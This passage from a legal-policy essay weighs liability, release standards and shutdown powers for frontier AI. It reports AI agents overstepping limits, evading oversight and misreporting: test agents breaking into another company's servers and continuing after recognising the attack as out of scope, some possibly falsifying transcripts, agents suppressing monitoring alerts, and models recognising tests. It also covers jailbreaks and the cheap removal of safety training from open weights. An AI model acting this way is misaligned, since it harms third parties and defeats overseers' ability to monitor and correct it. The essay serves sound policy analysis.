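Foreseeing fifty deaths takes more than foreseeing another break-in, because several more things would have to happen. The system would have to gain control of something that can kill many people, such as a chemical plant or a water supply, and then take a lethal step, either because its task seemed to require one or as a side effect. Mechanical safety devices and the staff on site would have to fail to prevent the deaths. All of this would have to happen before anyone could stop the system.

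The July attack is evidence about the last of these conditions. It lasted about two and a half days, and the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. The attack also shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate, but not that they would have taken a lethal step. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's questions for future inquiries include whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances. The answer would be far more useful to a court than another count of escapes.

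The risk of mass deaths depends heavily on the later steps. As a rough example, suppose that a developer loses control of its agents 80 times a year and that one loss in 20 leads to an intrusion. Suppose also that one intrusion in 100 reaches equipment that could kill more than 50 people, and that one in 50 of those intrusions does kill that many. The developer's agents would then cause such an event about once every 1,250 years on average.

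80 × 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.0008

The yearly chance of mass deaths would then be one in 1,250. Only the figure of 80 is based on evidence, and even that is a total for an unstated period. The other figures are assumptions, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

An expert who estimates such figures must also not treat the barriers as independent. A system that has defeated one barrier is more likely than average to defeat the next, so multiplying separate estimates for each barrier would understate the danger.

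A system acting without human direction is less likely to cause an engineered pandemic than a disaster at a factory. A system trying to cut costs might disable a safety interlock, but growing and releasing a virus would be a useful shortcut in few ordinary tasks. The system would also need people or robots to do the laboratory work. The incidents therefore give a drafter more reason to worry about industrial plants and infrastructure than about pathogens. They would be stronger evidence of a pandemic risk if developers gave agents control of automated biology laboratories.

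### Warnings or faulty tests

OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, used the same phrase in a joint statement. They argued that if researchers can't reliably stop their models from "going rogue", much of the digital infrastructure society relies on is at risk.

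Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects that language. She argues in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that people are mistaking a faulty reward function (a badly chosen measure of success) for autonomy. She says the system had instructions and access to perform the task, and adds that few people understand the limits of isolated test environments.

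The facts partly support her. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests, which testers must do to learn what the models are capable of. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete honestly. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, although they regard behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control.

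A faulty test helps explain why the agents tried to cheat, but it is a weaker explanation for why hundreds of them continued after recognising that the attack was out of scope. Real work also includes impossible tasks. The owner of the chemical works might set a cost target that no safe plant could meet, and a model with the same tendencies could respond the same way.

In court, the faulty-test explanation may hurt the developer more than the claim that the system went rogue. The developer has a respectable defence, at least the first time, if nobody could have predicted the behaviour, but a badly built test environment means it omitted an ordinary precaution. California makes this argument in its complaint and dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems. The root cause matters more for the remedy than for liability, since better isolation would fix a leaky test but not a tendency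 the model acquired in training.

### Applying the clauses to the July break-in

OpenAI did not release the experimental model in the sense used by SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Hugging Face suffered the attack but never received the model. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* uses the word differently when it describes the model as one that OpenAI "released" in July. CBS News reports that one of the two models involved was not public. The public availability of the other is irrelevant, because the copies that attacked were OpenAI's own.

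The conduct fits two of the listed causes, cyberattack and evasion of control. OpenAI could argue that its monitoring counted as human oversight, but that oversight was hardly meaningful, since it missed an attack that lasted more than two days.

The actual harm was far below the casualty and damage thresholds, so a prosecutor would need evidence that the test carried a material risk of harm above them. A case based on the risk of casualties would probably fail on the public facts. A case based on the risk of property damage is more plausible because many other companies rely on shared software platforms, but it would still need proof.

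Both definitions of catastrophic risk cover a developer's "development" and "use" of a model as well as its deployment, so the break-in is not exempt just because it began during a test. The evaluation exception in the definition of "deploy" only lets a developer give its model to outside evaluators without that counting as deployment.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July attack caused neither. The law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply. The duty to report could therefore depend on whether some agents falsified their transcripts, rather than on the attack by 700 of them on another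 company. The FRONTIER Act avoids this because it doesn't require an injury.

### Covering tests and internal use

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both regulate unreleased models, but they differ in how much discretion they give developers.

| Duty | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight | Large developers must explain how they decide whether to use a model internally |
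| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the Commerce Department accepts |
| Reporting a loss of control | Within 15 days of discovery, if it caused death or injury | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Outside assessment | Developers describe how they use third parties | A licensed body assesses the largest developers, including their internal use, at least every six months |

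Either deadline starts only when the developer finds out, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. The law therefore needs to require monitoring as well as reporting. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models under training or evaluation. According to Engadget, the proposal concerns conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It would fit the July attack well, but a drafter worried about mass casualties should extend it to conduct that could compromise physical equipment, even when no confidential information is at risk.

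The release bans are weaker here than the reporting laws. Like SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, the draft ban set out earlier exempts training and evaluation. That would have excused the July test completely, however badly OpenAI had isolated it. The exemption should depend on containment:

The exceptions for training and evaluation apply only if the developer isolates the model from systems whose owners have not agreed to the test, and monitors it well enough to detect and stop an escape promptly.

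If a developer lost the exemption, the state would still have to prove an unreasonable catastrophic risk to show that the developer had broken the ban. In the July case, the state might well fail to prove this. Failing to contain a dangerous test should therefore be a separate breach, punishable by a fine, like releasing a model without the required tests.

Developers can object that they have to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, and that penalties for accidents will discourage the tests the public most needs. This is a good reason not to punish a developer merely because an agent escaped. Under the rule above, punishment would depend on whether the developer took precautions it could have arranged before the test began. The rule would make some experiments slower and more expensive, particularly those that need a live internet connection, but without it, companies that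 never agreed to take part would bear the losses from accidents.

The law needs no special exemption for internal use outside tests. Using a model to draft letters creates no catastrophic risk, but a developer that puts a model in charge of its own chemical plant may create one without ever releasing the model. Such a developer can't rely entirely on monitoring software. According to the Associated Press, California claims that OpenAI disclosed in October that its internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A model that runs dangerous equipment therefore needs at least one safeguard outside its control, such as a mechanical interlock or an operator with a separate switch.

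## Deciding whether a release was reckless

A judge who has heard the evidence on uplift, safeguards and escapes still has to decide whether one company was reckless on one particular day. The legal definition sets out what a prosecutor must prove, but it gives no order of work and doesn't identify the documents that matter. Five questions can supply both:

1. What did the developer know, or refuse to learn?
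2. How much risk did the release add once the safeguards were in place?
3. What benefit did the developer claim, and could a safer form of release have secured it?
4. How far did the decision depart from careful practice?
5. Could the developer reverse it?

The judge should answer these questions as of the day of release, whatever happened afterwards. If nobody at the company was aware of the risk, a charge of recklessness fails, but the judge can still consider the remaining questions in a civil claim. Reversibility belongs in the test because a developer that can undo a mistake needs less certainty before it acts, though reversibility is not a separate element of recklessness.

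### What the developer knew

A judge should start with the developer's own test report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections on the tests for two levels of biological danger, on safeguards, and on later changes to the document. The judge also needs the underlying results and their dates, because a finding that reached managers after the launch can't show what they knew before it.

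Outside evaluators have less reason to reassure the company, but the judge must check what they examined. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research of whether the model behaves as its developer intends (its alignment), but a good result on alignment is not evidence of whether the model could help someone engineer a pathogen.

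A low score on a test of a model's abilities doesn't always excuse a developer for releasing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU law, treats a single test result as a lower bound, since better tools may later draw out more of the model's abilities. A company that has published that view can hardly claim that one low score convinced it the model was harmless. The claim is weaker still if the model can tell when it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did.

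A staff warning can prove awareness better than a test report, because it shows that a named person was told about a particular danger. But every large developer probably employs someone who thinks the next model is too dangerous, so an objection alone proves little. The judge should consider whether the employee who gave the warning had relevant expertise, whether anyone could have checked the claim, and what the managers did next. Managers need to answer a specific warning such as "The virology filter fails when the user writes in Portuguese", but may not need to answer a general one such as "We are moving too fast". A manager who had the filter retested and got a good result has a strong defence, even if the retest later turned out to be wrong.

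Managers who know that written objections to a release will end up in court may discourage people from writing them. The statute should therefore require the developer to keep these objections, and the replies to them, in the file that the responsible officer signs before release.

A developer's refusal to learn about a model's risks also leaves records, which might include a cancelled booking with a testing laboratory, an email rejecting an outside evaluator, or the log of a test that stopped after an hour when earlier models were tested for a week.

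### The risk left after safeguards

The added risk is the difference between what attackers could do with the protected model and what they could do without it. OpenAI's governance framework compares the biological help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a gradual build-up over many releases still counts.

Figures for safeguards also need care. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The previous model refused 59%. This is a real improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give him a 59% chance of at least one success:

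1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and the calculation leaves out the other protections, such as filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. A more useful record would show how often skilled testers completed a whole harmful task with every protection switched on, and how long the company took to notice them.

Safeguards can get worse from one version to the next. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the two GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and that OpenAI then adjusted their limits. thezvi says the adjustment only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI can point out that it tested the models, found a fault and acted before release. A court would need the results of the tests OpenAI ran after the adjustment to judge whether the company did enough.

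The tests must also match how the developer meant to use the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that they were off as part of the testing. Good results for the public version of a model are little help in judging an internal version without the same protections.

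### Whether the benefits outweighed the risk

The FRONTIER Act contains a standard for weighing a release. Under the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Licensed assessors would apply this standard to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The standard governs assessments rather than banning releases, and the assessments would not cover a start-up that publishes dangerous weights.

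The standard rightly gives a developer credit for the good its model does, but it is weak when the developer could release the model in more than one way. Suppose that publishing the weights would create a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an outbreak that kills a million people, and that hosting the model with tested safeguards would cut that chance by 95%. Suppose also that the developer expects the model to speed up medical research, and that researchers could do nearly all of this work through hosted access.

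| Form of release | Lives saved a year | Expected deaths a year | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hosted with tested safeguards | 1,100 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Published weights | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 |

Publishing the weights meets the Act's standard, because 1,200 is more than 1,000. But it is much worse than hosting, because it saves only 100 more lives a year and causes 950 more deaths. The definition compares the benefits and risk of the release as a whole, and doesn't require the developer to choose a better form of release. A judge should therefore count only the extra benefit over the safest practical alternative.

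Both sides of the comparison may also be guesses. The earlier estimates of pandemic risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the published weights might cause 100 deaths a year or 10,000. The release easily passes the Act's standard at the low figure and fails badly at the high one. The estimate of lives saved is no more certain, and it is usually written by the company that wants to release the model, which could pass by choosing convenient numbers.

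Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. Hosting would still pass if the risk were ten times higher, because it would then kill 500 people and save 1,100. Publishing the weights would be as good as hosting only if the risk were about a tenth of the estimate. If plausible figures support opposite conclusions, the developer should choose a release it can reverse, or wait for better evidence.

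In a criminal trial, uncertainty favours the defendant, because a jury can't convict if the prosecutor's estimate is only as plausible as the company's. The best estimate for the prosecutor to use is therefore one the developer wrote down before the release. Under its governance framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail. A statute should require every developer covered by the ban to write such a document before release. A judge has good reason to give little weight to an account of the benefits that a company produces only after someone sues.

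The comparison should also include the drawbacks of safer forms of release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing overhead. OpenAI also admits that its limits on GPT-6.2 obstruct some legitimate research into software flaws. Drawbacks like these could outweigh a small reduction in risk, but they could hardly outweigh 950 expected deaths a year.

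### Safety policies as evidence of care

Industry practice shows which precautions were available, although a whole industry can be careless. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, coded the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Almost none acknowledged dangerous AI capabilities as a risk, so ordinary corporate behaviour would be far too low a standard for a frontier developer. A judge should instead compare the developer with companies that train similar models, several of which aren't listed and so don't appear in the study.

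Those companies publish safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But a prosecutor could use the 54% figure, because at least one competitor has already committed to each practice behind it.

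Many of the commitments are too vague to break. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

A company's compliance with its own safety policy may also prove little about whether a release was reckless. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, an internal safety group recommends safeguards. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, point out that the chief executive appoints the group, can reject its advice and can make decisions without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, but the chief executive co-led that committee when they wrote the paper.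 A judge should ask whether the chief executive overruled the safety group on this release, and why.

Companies also change their safety policies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. This has some merit, since a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one take the lead, but a rival's progress doesn't make Anthropic's own model safer.

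If a company promised to pause when a model failed a certain test and later revised that promise, the old promise is evidence that it once considered a pause feasible. The promise shouldn't bind the company forever, because developers would then stop making promises. The timing of the revision is better evidence of fault, since a change made the week after a model fails the old test looks like an excuse, while one that follows months of open debate is ordinary policymaking. In either case, the judge should assess how far the company departed from careful practice by looking at what the best comparable developers do, and not just at the company's latest policy.

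### Restricted and withheld models

Companies' actions are better evidence than their promises. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then planned a general release, but with the most advanced cyber functions initially limited to a small group of testers.

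Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after that decision.

These cases show that a developer can sell most of a model's functions while restricting the dangerous ones, and that it can survive cancelling a product. A defendant that claims it had to choose between full release and no release would need to explain why it couldn't restrict the dangerous functions instead. The comparison is limited because OpenAI is far richer than most developers and its restrictions on Astra concerned hacking, not pathogens. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because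 the model's faults made it a worse product.

A high danger rating doesn't by itself make a release reckless, so the judge has to decide whether the protections were adequate. In October OpenAI sold another model at the Critical level, GPT-6.1 Terra, to a wide range of customers with the protections it had built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

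Reports about GPT-6.2 show why that can be hard to establish. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* claims that the new models give any paying customer abilities comparable to those OpenAI had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits, leaving the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Both reports could be right, because a model can have an ability that ordinary customers can't easily use. The judge should care most about what a determined customer could get the model to do.

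### Whether "others have released it" is a defence

Many defendants will argue that a rival had already released something just as dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework lets the chief executive deploy more dangerous systems, especially if other developers do. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

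The argument that a rival has already released a similar model has some merit, since a second release may then add little danger. But it holds only if the rival's model is equally helpful and people can keep a copy, which they can't if the rival only hosts it.

The argument also reduces the benefits the developer can claim. Suppose that 90% of would-be attackers could get the same help from an existing open-weight model. In the earlier example, publishing the weights instead of hosting the model would then add 95 expected deaths a year instead of 950. But if the existing model is as good as the developer says, it would also provide about 90% of the benefits, so publishing would save only ten extra lives instead of 100. Publication would seem justified if only the deaths were adjusted, because 95 is slightly less than 100. The developer could avoid the reduction in benefits by showing that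 its new model is much more useful than the old one but no more dangerous, for instance because it is better at translation and no better at biology.

As with causation, the argument that "others have released it" should therefore count as evidence but not as a complete defence, and the developer should have to support it with a comparison made before release. The statute should also copy OpenAI's condition that the developer's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues warn that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry over time.

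### Open-weight release

Records that show whether a developer could reverse a hosted release include a tested shutdown procedure, the time it took to withdraw earlier models, and a list of everyone who held a copy. No shutdown procedure exists for published weights. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights is one of the changes that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A new assessment is sensible because a report on the hosted version relies on safeguards that anyone who downloads the weights can remove.

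Safeguards can be cheap to remove once a model's weights are public. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200, while largely keeping its general abilities. Filters on the developer's servers don't affect downloaded copies, which run elsewhere.

A developer can instead filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biological threat material in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their models resisted extensive attempts to retrain them on such material, but could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The models were also far smaller than frontier models. The method is a worthwhile precaution, but a developer would need its own tests to claim that filtering had made a frontier model safe to publish.

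The danger can also grow after publication as people find better ways to prompt the model or connect it to other tools, and by then the developer can only warn people. The judge should therefore consider the risk over the whole period in which attackers might find the model useful. For example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an outbreak becomes about one in 200 over five years.

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that even these versions were less capable than its o3 model, and that they added little to what existing open models could already do in biology. The comparison with existing models is open to the objections above, but this way of testing is sound. A developer that publishes a powerful model without testing how dangerous others could make it departs far from careful practice.

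Defenders of open-weight release say it has benefits that hosting can't fully replace. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can study how the model works, repeat each other's experiments and rely on a version that nobody will withdraw. Users in poorer countries can adapt it cheaply, and no single company decides who may use it. If OpenAI's filters wrongly blocked a security researcher, they could continue their work on an open model. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

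Most of these benefits don't require the most dangerous model available. A hospital summarising patient notes doesn't need a model that can help culture viruses. Developers can also offer researchers supervised access to the weights, publish a version with the dangerous knowledge removed, or host a model for several months before deciding whether to publish it. None of these options fully protects users' independence from the developer, which is a good reason to apply the ban only to models that could cause a catastrophe and leave the great majority of open models alone.

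Defenders can add that open models lag behind the best hosted models, so the worst dangers will appear first in hosted systems. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines tests of general ability, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE. The gap gives governments and DNA suppliers some time to prepare. But the index doesn't measure help with pathogens, and a model can be dangerous without being the best. In late 2026, an open model a year behind the best could have abilities similar to those that led several companies to add biological safeguards in 2025, and its users could remove any safeguards it had.

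### Four releases judged

The figures in these examples are assumptions, chosen to show how the five questions work together. The first two columns use the model from the earlier comparison.

| | Hosted with tested safeguards | Weights published over a staff warning | Untested biology model, weights published | Internal agent after a known escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of mass deaths | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 |
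| Deaths if it happens | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million | 200 |
| Expected deaths a year | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 |
| Safer option | Limit access further | Hosted access | A $200,000 test before release | Isolation costing $10 million a year |
| Reversible? | Yes, within hours | No | No | Partly |
| Likely finding | Not reckless | Reckless | Negligent, or reckless if someone avoided the test | Reckless if managers knew it could reach dangerous equipment |

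**Hosted access with tested safeguards.** The developer knows that the model would be dangerous without safeguards. Outside testers find that the safeguards stop 95% of harmful attempts, and the developer records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The benefits exceed the expected deaths even if the risk estimate is ten times too low. If the safeguards failed completely and the developer took a month to notice, the expected loss would be about 83 lives (1,000 a year ÷ 12), after which it could withdraw the model. The release isn't reckless, but leaving the model online after learning of such a failure might be. The judge should treat that as a new decision and answer the five questions again.

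**A company publishes the same model's weights despite a staff warning.** Two days before publication, a company biologist reports that she removed the safeguards in an afternoon and that the model then guided a novice through a difficult procedure. The chief executive reads her report, so he is plainly aware of the risk, but he orders no further test and publishes the weights to win customers from a rival. Hosting the model instead of publishing its weights would still have saved 1,100 of the 1,200 lives and avoided 950 expected deaths a year. He also skipped the kind of test that OpenAI ran on its own open models, and nobody can now withdraw the weights.

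His best defence is that the biologist's figures were too high. If the true risk was a tenth as large, publishing would have been about as good as hosting. But he had no evidence for the lower figure when he decided, and a short delay might have provided some. A jury could reasonably convict him, but would be much less likely to if an independent laboratory had repeated her experiment before publication and found no such help.

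Suppose a start-up trains a small model on virus genomes and publishes the weights without testing it. Suppose also that 5% of such models are dangerous, and that each dangerous one adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an outbreak killing two million people. Publishing an untested model would then cause 100 deaths a year on average. A $200,000 test that identifies four in five dangerous models would prevent 80 of those deaths. At $10 million a life, the value used earlier, the test is worth $800 million a year. It would still be worth its cost if the risk were a thousand times smaller.

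Skipping the test was negligent, and releasing the model without it would also be a separate offence by the company. Whether the founders were reckless depends on what they knew. If one of them cancelled the test because a bad result would delay the launch, a jury could infer that they knew of the risk. Ignorance would be harder to believe because others in their field had taken precautions against the same danger. The developers of Evo 2, a large genome model released in 2025, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data for this reason.

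**An agent run internally after a known escape.** A company's agent escapes its test environment and enters another firm's server. A month later, with nothing fixed, the company puts the agent to work on a network that also serves its chemical works. The agent will run 50,000 long tasks a year, and past tests suggest that it escapes its limits in one task out of 1,000, or 50 times a year. If one escape in 5,000 would kill 200 people, the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year. The assumed rate of one in 5,000 is twenty times the rate assumed earlier for losses of control in general, because the agent shares a network with the chemical works.

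Isolating the agent would prevent 95% of this risk, or 1.9 expected deaths a year, a benefit valued at $19 million. Isolation costs $10 million, so it is worthwhile, but it wouldn't be if the risk were half as large. It would also prevent break-ins, which strengthens the case for it.

The company acted very differently from how other developers responded to similar failures. OpenAI wrote in its August account that it kept many of its projects paused until it could move them to stricter security. For Astra, it also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, according to its safety overview. It based another test on the Hugging Face attack. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. A company that had run such a test on its agent would have had some evidence that the danger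 had fallen, though a model that recognises tests might behave better in them than in real work.

The company can stop the agent, but it can't undo a gas release or be sure of finding every copy the agent has made. The verdict depends on what the managers knew. If they knew only that the agent had entered a web server, they can argue that deaths at the chemical works were a different kind of harm from any they had noticed. If an engineer had told them that the two networks were connected, that defence would probably fail.

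## Stopping a release, punishing one, and the legal limits on both

A verdict of recklessness comes after the release, when published weights can no longer be recalled. To prevent the harm, a government needs the power to stop a model before it is released. Officials with that power will sometimes stop a safe model and sometimes act too late, so the law has to specify who decides, what evidence they need and how long a stop can last.

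### Four ways to stop a model

Two bills in Congress, one private draft and one European law answer these questions differently.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AEGIS draft, from press reports | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at Commerce's request | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
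| Required finding | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed kind | A serious incident that has already happened | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| What the order can stop | Development, deployment and internal use | Release or use | Deployment and perhaps internal use, but not training | Availability on the EU market |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Not reported | No stated limit | No stated limit |
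| Review | A hearing inside the department, then a court | A court decides from the start | An appeal to the Secretary, who has five days to decide | The EU's courts |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $10 million a day, and ten years in prison if wilful | Not reported | $20 million a day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | Introduced July 2026; one sponsor is rewriting it | No introduction reported | Introduced July 2026 | In force; the power to fine began in August 2026 |

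Under the FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, the Secretary of Commerce starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step when there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

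The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has thirty days from the request to hold it and decide. The government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons and renew it every 90 days by making a new finding on the current facts.

An order can be narrow, for example requiring a developer to switch off only a model's laboratory advice. It must state the conditions that would end it, and the Secretary has fourteen days to answer a request to lift it.

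The weak point is that no court can review a provisional order until a final order follows, except on a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, no court ever decides whether it was justified. The Secretary can't issue a second order on the same facts, but an official who disliked a company could still spoil one product launch without defending the decision to a judge.

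Anthropic's AEGIS draft requires a court to rule before a model is suspended. According to CNA, outside evaluators who find an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and Commerce can then ask the court to suspend the model. This gives developers more protection against a vindictive official. But the draft also requires the unusually detailed proof described earlier, and a judge with no technical staff might need weeks to hear the experts.

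The AI Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold, but it lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after an incident. An incident qualifies if a model's unintended conduct kills ten people or does $100 million in damage, or if a model escapes control, resists a shutdown or hides its actions from monitoring. By the time a contagious virus has killed ten people, the outbreak may already be out of control. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face.

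It usefully adds a duty to prepare. Companies must be able to shut their models down or face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and the government must verify that they have obeyed a shutdown order. The FRONTIER Act has neither rule. Preparation matters because a shutdown order would accomplish little if the developer discovered only then that it couldn't find every running copy.

Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a provider reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request. It can also demand access to the model to evaluate it. But the Act sets no emergency timetable, and the Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. A provider can sue, but the Commission's measure stays in effect unless the court suspends it.

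A drafter could combine the best of these by letting the Secretary issue an order at once, as in the FRONTIER Act, but requiring the Secretary to defend it before a judge within fourteen days. Federal courts usually set the same limit on a restraining order granted without hearing the other side.

None of the American proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Representative Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. Instead, Representative Trahan began reworking the bill. She may advance it without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting, override only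 weaker state laws, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trahan's party will then control both chambers. But it will hold about 259 House seats, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto from President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI as "negative forces".

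### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped two models without using any of these laws. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

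The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak. In the demonstration it reviewed, someone had got Fable 5 to find a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could find them too, and that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. This is only Anthropic's account, and the government never published a full one of its own.

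The department relied on export control law, which lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. It normally uses these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. Applying one to every foreign national was unprecedented.

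The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in listed countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. The department also had to treat a conversation with a model inside the United States as an export. Its rules do count the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but a Fable user never receives the weights or the source code. The rules even exclude the release of compiled software, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

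The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, as Anthropic itself has often warned. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted it a week later.

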